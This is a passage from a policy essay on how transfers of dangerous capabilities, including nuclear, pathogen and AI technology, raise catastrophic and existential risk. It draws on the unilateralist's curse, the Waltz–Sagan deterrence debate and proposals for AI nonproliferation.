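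The formula is the same as before, except that p is now the chance that one agent makes this mistake. In one of the paper's examples, the harm equals one standard deviation of the error, so a single agent wrongly acts about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one agent wrongly acts is about 50% with four agents and 87% with twelve.

Bostrom and colleagues give the secret of the hydrogen bomb as a real case. Four governments are thought to have known how it worked and kept quiet. In the late 1970s the staff of an American magazine, the Progressive, worked out the mechanism and published it because they believed secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. A government deciding whether to give an ally a powerful AI model, or a company deciding whether to publish one, is in the same position as the magazine, because it can spread the capability even if everyone else who has it decides to wait.

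As a remedy, "The Unilateralist's Curse" proposes a "principle of conformity": the more agents there are who could have acted but didn't, the more reluctant an agent should be to act alone. In another of the paper's examples, an agent who is the only one able to act should do so if it estimates that the action has any positive value, but one of four such agents should act only if its estimate exceeds one standard deviation.

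*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on LessWrong, replies that sensible agents would already do something like this. An agent's choice matters only if nobody else acts, and the others' restraint is evidence that the action is a bad idea. In the post's example, there are 15 agents whose impressions are right 75% of the time, and a rational agent with a favourable impression would act only about 15% of the time. The chance that someone takes a harmful action is then about 43%, compared with 99% if everyone follows their own impression. A 43% chance is still high, and a majority vote would do much better.

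Secretive governments would struggle to reason like this, because they often do not know who else has a capability or has decided not to share it. The model also leaves out motives such as earning money or hurting an enemy, so it probably understates how readily a self-interested ruler would share.

The same mathematics can work against controls, because one objector can stop an agreement that needs everyone's consent, as Russia did when it vetoed the UN panel on North Korea. Acting alone is also sometimes right. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle discouraging unilateral action.

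### From catastrophe to existential risk

Most global catastrophes would leave survivors who could rebuild. Suppose one in a hundred would be existential, meaning it would destroy humanity's long-term potential. Under these inputs, going from three holders to twelve adds 31 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe and about 0.3 points to the chance of an existential one. The table shows how the size of this risk factor changes when one input changes at a time.

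| Inputs | Chance of catastrophe, three holders | Chance of catastrophe, twelve holders | Added existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.1%, 50 years, one in 100 existential | 14% | 45% | 0.31 points |
| p implied by the nuclear experts | 4% | 16% | 0.12 points |
| p implied by the superforecasters | 1% | 3% | 0.02 points |
| p = 1% | 78% | Over 99% | 0.22 points |
| 10 years | 3% | 11% | 0.08 points |
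| p halves every ten years | 4% | 16% | 0.12 points |
| One in ten existential | 14% | 45% | 3.1 points |
| One in 1,000 existential | 14% | 45% | 0.03 points |

The table shows a lower added risk when p rises to 1% only because it counts just the first catastrophe, which three holders would probably cause anyway. If every catastrophe had its own 1-in-100 chance of being existential, the extra holders would add about 0.45 percentage points at a p of 0.1% and more than 4 at a p of 1%.

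The share of catastrophes that become existential matters as much as any other term in the formula, but there is almost no evidence about it. In a 2022 forecasting tournament that Williams and colleagues describe, 12 experts put the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 8%. Experts in the tournament gave a median of 0.55% for extinction through nuclear war by then. The ratio is about one in 15, but it applies to disasters far larger than ten million deaths, so one in a hundred is a defensible guess for a nuclear catastrophe. The share could be much higher for a pathogen designed to kill as many people as possible, and much lower for an attack on power grids.

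All these figures assume that the transfers happen. They say nothing about how likely a regime is to make them.

### How arming a client could start a larger war

Transfers of drones and conventional missiles can add to the risk of catastrophe, even though these weapons could not threaten civilisation themselves, because they can draw great powers into a war. A better-armed client may take risks it used to avoid, or its enemy may attack before the new weapons are ready. The supplier may then join the fighting because it has advisers in the country or fears looking weak if its client loses. If another great power protects the enemy, the two powers could end up fighting each other with arsenals far larger than anything either gave away.

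When China bombarded Jinmen, Khrushchev worried that the conflict could escalate to nuclear war, and nuclear experts have similar worries now. In a survey by Williams and colleagues, the median expert said that violent conflict between Russia and NATO would triple the risk of nuclear catastrophe, and that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would roughly double it. By these figures, a transfer that raised the chance of a Russia–NATO conflict by one percentage point would add about 0.1 points to the risk of nuclear catastrophe by 2045. One more nuclear state of average danger would add about 0.5 points. But governments transfer conventional weapons constantly and nuclear technology very rarely, so conventional transfers could add more risk in total.

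Ord's estimates make great-power war look more important. He put total existential risk over the coming century at about one in six and attributed a tenth of that, or roughly 1.7 percentage points, to great-power war. If that risk rises in proportion to the chance of war, transfers that made such a war 10% more likely would add about 0.17 points. His guess includes dangers besides nuclear weapons, such as rivals rushing to build new technologies.

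Waltz did not expect great powers to join smaller countries' nuclear wars. He thought the United States and the Soviet Union would risk no more in other people's crises than they had in their own, and that both would want to withdraw if a regional nuclear confrontation threatened to spread. Recent events fit this view. Western countries have armed Ukraine against Russia for years, and American officials said that Iran had images from Chinese sources before it killed three American soldiers in Jordan. Neither led to open war between great powers. Still, if each such crisis had a 3% chance of escalating, there would be about a three in four chance that none of ten would escalate.

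AI could make these crises harder to manage. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI-assisted cyberattacks are hard to trace, which raises the danger of escalation between great powers. A victim might think the supplier ordered an attack when the client had acted alone. Hendrycks and colleagues also expect states to sabotage any rival AI project that threatens their survival, first by spying and hacking and, at the extreme, with missile strikes on data centres. They think this threat could keep the peace between superpowers, as nuclear deterrence has, provided that reckless governments do not get large numbers of chips. A regime that built big data centres for a reckless client would undermine that condition and could make the client's territory a target.

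### What would have happened anyway

A transfer adds only the holder-years that would not otherwise have existed. If nine recipients would have acquired the capability on their own five years later, the transfers add 45 holder-years instead of 450, and the extra chance of catastrophe falls from 31 percentage points to about 2.5.

For AI the difference may be even smaller. Open-weight models trail the best public ones by a few months, and giving nine recipients a model three months early would add only about 0.1 points. The wider danger would remain, because after three months anyone with enough computing power could use the model. The objection that transfers make little difference is weaker for AI systems that nobody plans to publish, such as a model trained on a secret weapons programme.

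Democracies also lose control of dangerous tools. Dubber and Lazar describe how a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that the US National Security Agency had developed. North Korea then used one of them in WannaCry and Russia used it in NotPetya, two of the most damaging cyberattacks on record.

The risk an entrenched autocracy adds is the risk from the capabilities it spreads minus the risk from what another government in its place would have spread. If the autocracy's transfers led to twelve holders of a capability and a comparable democracy's sales and leaks would have led to nine, the autocracy would add about 9 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe and 0.09 percentage points to existential risk. If the democracy would have spread the capability to more holders, both risks would be lower under the autocracy.

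### Waltz, Sagan and the value of deterrence

Waltz would object to this calculation because it treats each new holder as a danger. He argued that nuclear weapons prevent wars by making it obvious how destructive a war would be. Before 1914 a government could imagine a quick and profitable victory, but nobody can overlook what even a few warheads would do to a city. A country that can deter invaders has less need to seize territory for its own protection, and its will to defend its land is normally stronger than an attacker's will to take it. He also expected weak states to be more careful than strong ones because they have more to fear. In the model's terms, another holder might lower everyone's chance of war by more than the risk it adds.

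Scott Sagan, another political scientist, answered him in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, a later book that sets out their debate. Sagan agreed that nuclear deterrence can work but thought it had three requirements that real governments might not meet:

- **No preventive war.** A state must not attack a rival that is still building its first weapons. Sagan argued that military officers are more open to such attacks than civilians, because they tend to see war as likely in the long run and leave the aftermath to politicians.
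- **Forces that can survive an attack.** Otherwise each side has a reason to strike first.
- **No accidental or unauthorised use.** Large organisations rely on fixed routines, and their parts often pursue their own interests.

Many new nuclear states have military governments or weak civilian ones. Rulers who fear a coup promote officers for loyalty instead of competence. Sagan compared the Cold War to thin ice that two countries once crossed safely but others should not expect to.

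The blog Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) calls the debate between Waltz and Sagan an unfair fight because a single disaster would vindicate Sagan, while Waltz needs every crisis to end well. But Waltz has a good case that nuclear weapons make leaders cautious, and if they have prevented even one more war on the scale of the Second World War, they have saved tens of millions of lives. For existential risk, though, Sagan's argument seems stronger, since fewer conventional wars would hardly make up for even a slightly higher chance of a disaster from which nobody recovers.

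Both sides of this disagreement discuss whether great powers should help new nuclear states manage their weapons safely, which would be a capability transfer meant to reduce p. Sagan supported sharing some safety technology but feared that doing so might encourage governments to keep large arsenals ready to fire.

An entrenched ruler who no longer feared a coup could promote competent officers, which would remove one of Sagan's worries about the supplier but not about its clients. Waltz's argument also fits AI and pathogens badly. He favoured slow spread, which gives governments time to learn caution, and warned that rapid spread could be destabilising, but someone can copy an AI model in hours. An armed group with no territory and a weapon that is hard to trace also has less reason to be cautious than the states he had in mind. Cimbala (2017), in *Nuclear Proliferation in the Twenty-First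 Century*, adds that a world of several regional nuclear rivalries would differ from the two-sided Cold War on which much of this thinking is based.

### The case for AI nonproliferation

Hendrycks and colleagues accept that some dangerous technology should spread. They would share defensive tools widely but restrict anything that favours attackers and could cause a catastrophe. This includes AI that can design pathogens, because a cure takes longer to develop than a disease takes to spread, and AI that can attack infrastructure, because many power and water systems run software that their operators have not updated for years.

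For chips, they propose controls like those on enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence naming the buyer, owners would report every resale or move, and a chip could stop working unless it regularly received a coded approval. For model weights, they want security good enough to stop terrorists and disloyal employees. They think keeping out a superpower's spies is unrealistic, and that trying would drive away foreign researchers American companies depend on. They also want an international agreement not to publish the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist. Companies that offer hosted access would check who their customers are before letting them use a model's expert virology skills.

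They expect rival governments to cooperate out of self-interest, because no superpower gains when a terrorist acquires a pathogen. The United States worked with both the Soviet Union and China to limit weapons of mass destruction, and after the Soviet collapse it helped Russia secure its nuclear material and chemical weapons. This expectation fits the record of Soviet and Chinese restraint and applies most clearly to a dominant regime with much to lose.

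The plan is much weaker against a regime that wants to arm a client. Dubber and Lazar urge governments never to give autonomous cyberweapons to proxies, which may lack the discipline to control them, but they doubt that a ban would work because inspectors could not verify compliance. An agreement to restrict the publication of model weights would fail if a single capable developer stayed outside it, as the unilateralist's curse implies. Chip controls would slow smugglers and limit how many AI agents a client could run. But the supplier's own government licenses the shipments, so a ruler who has decided to arm a proxy can approve them.
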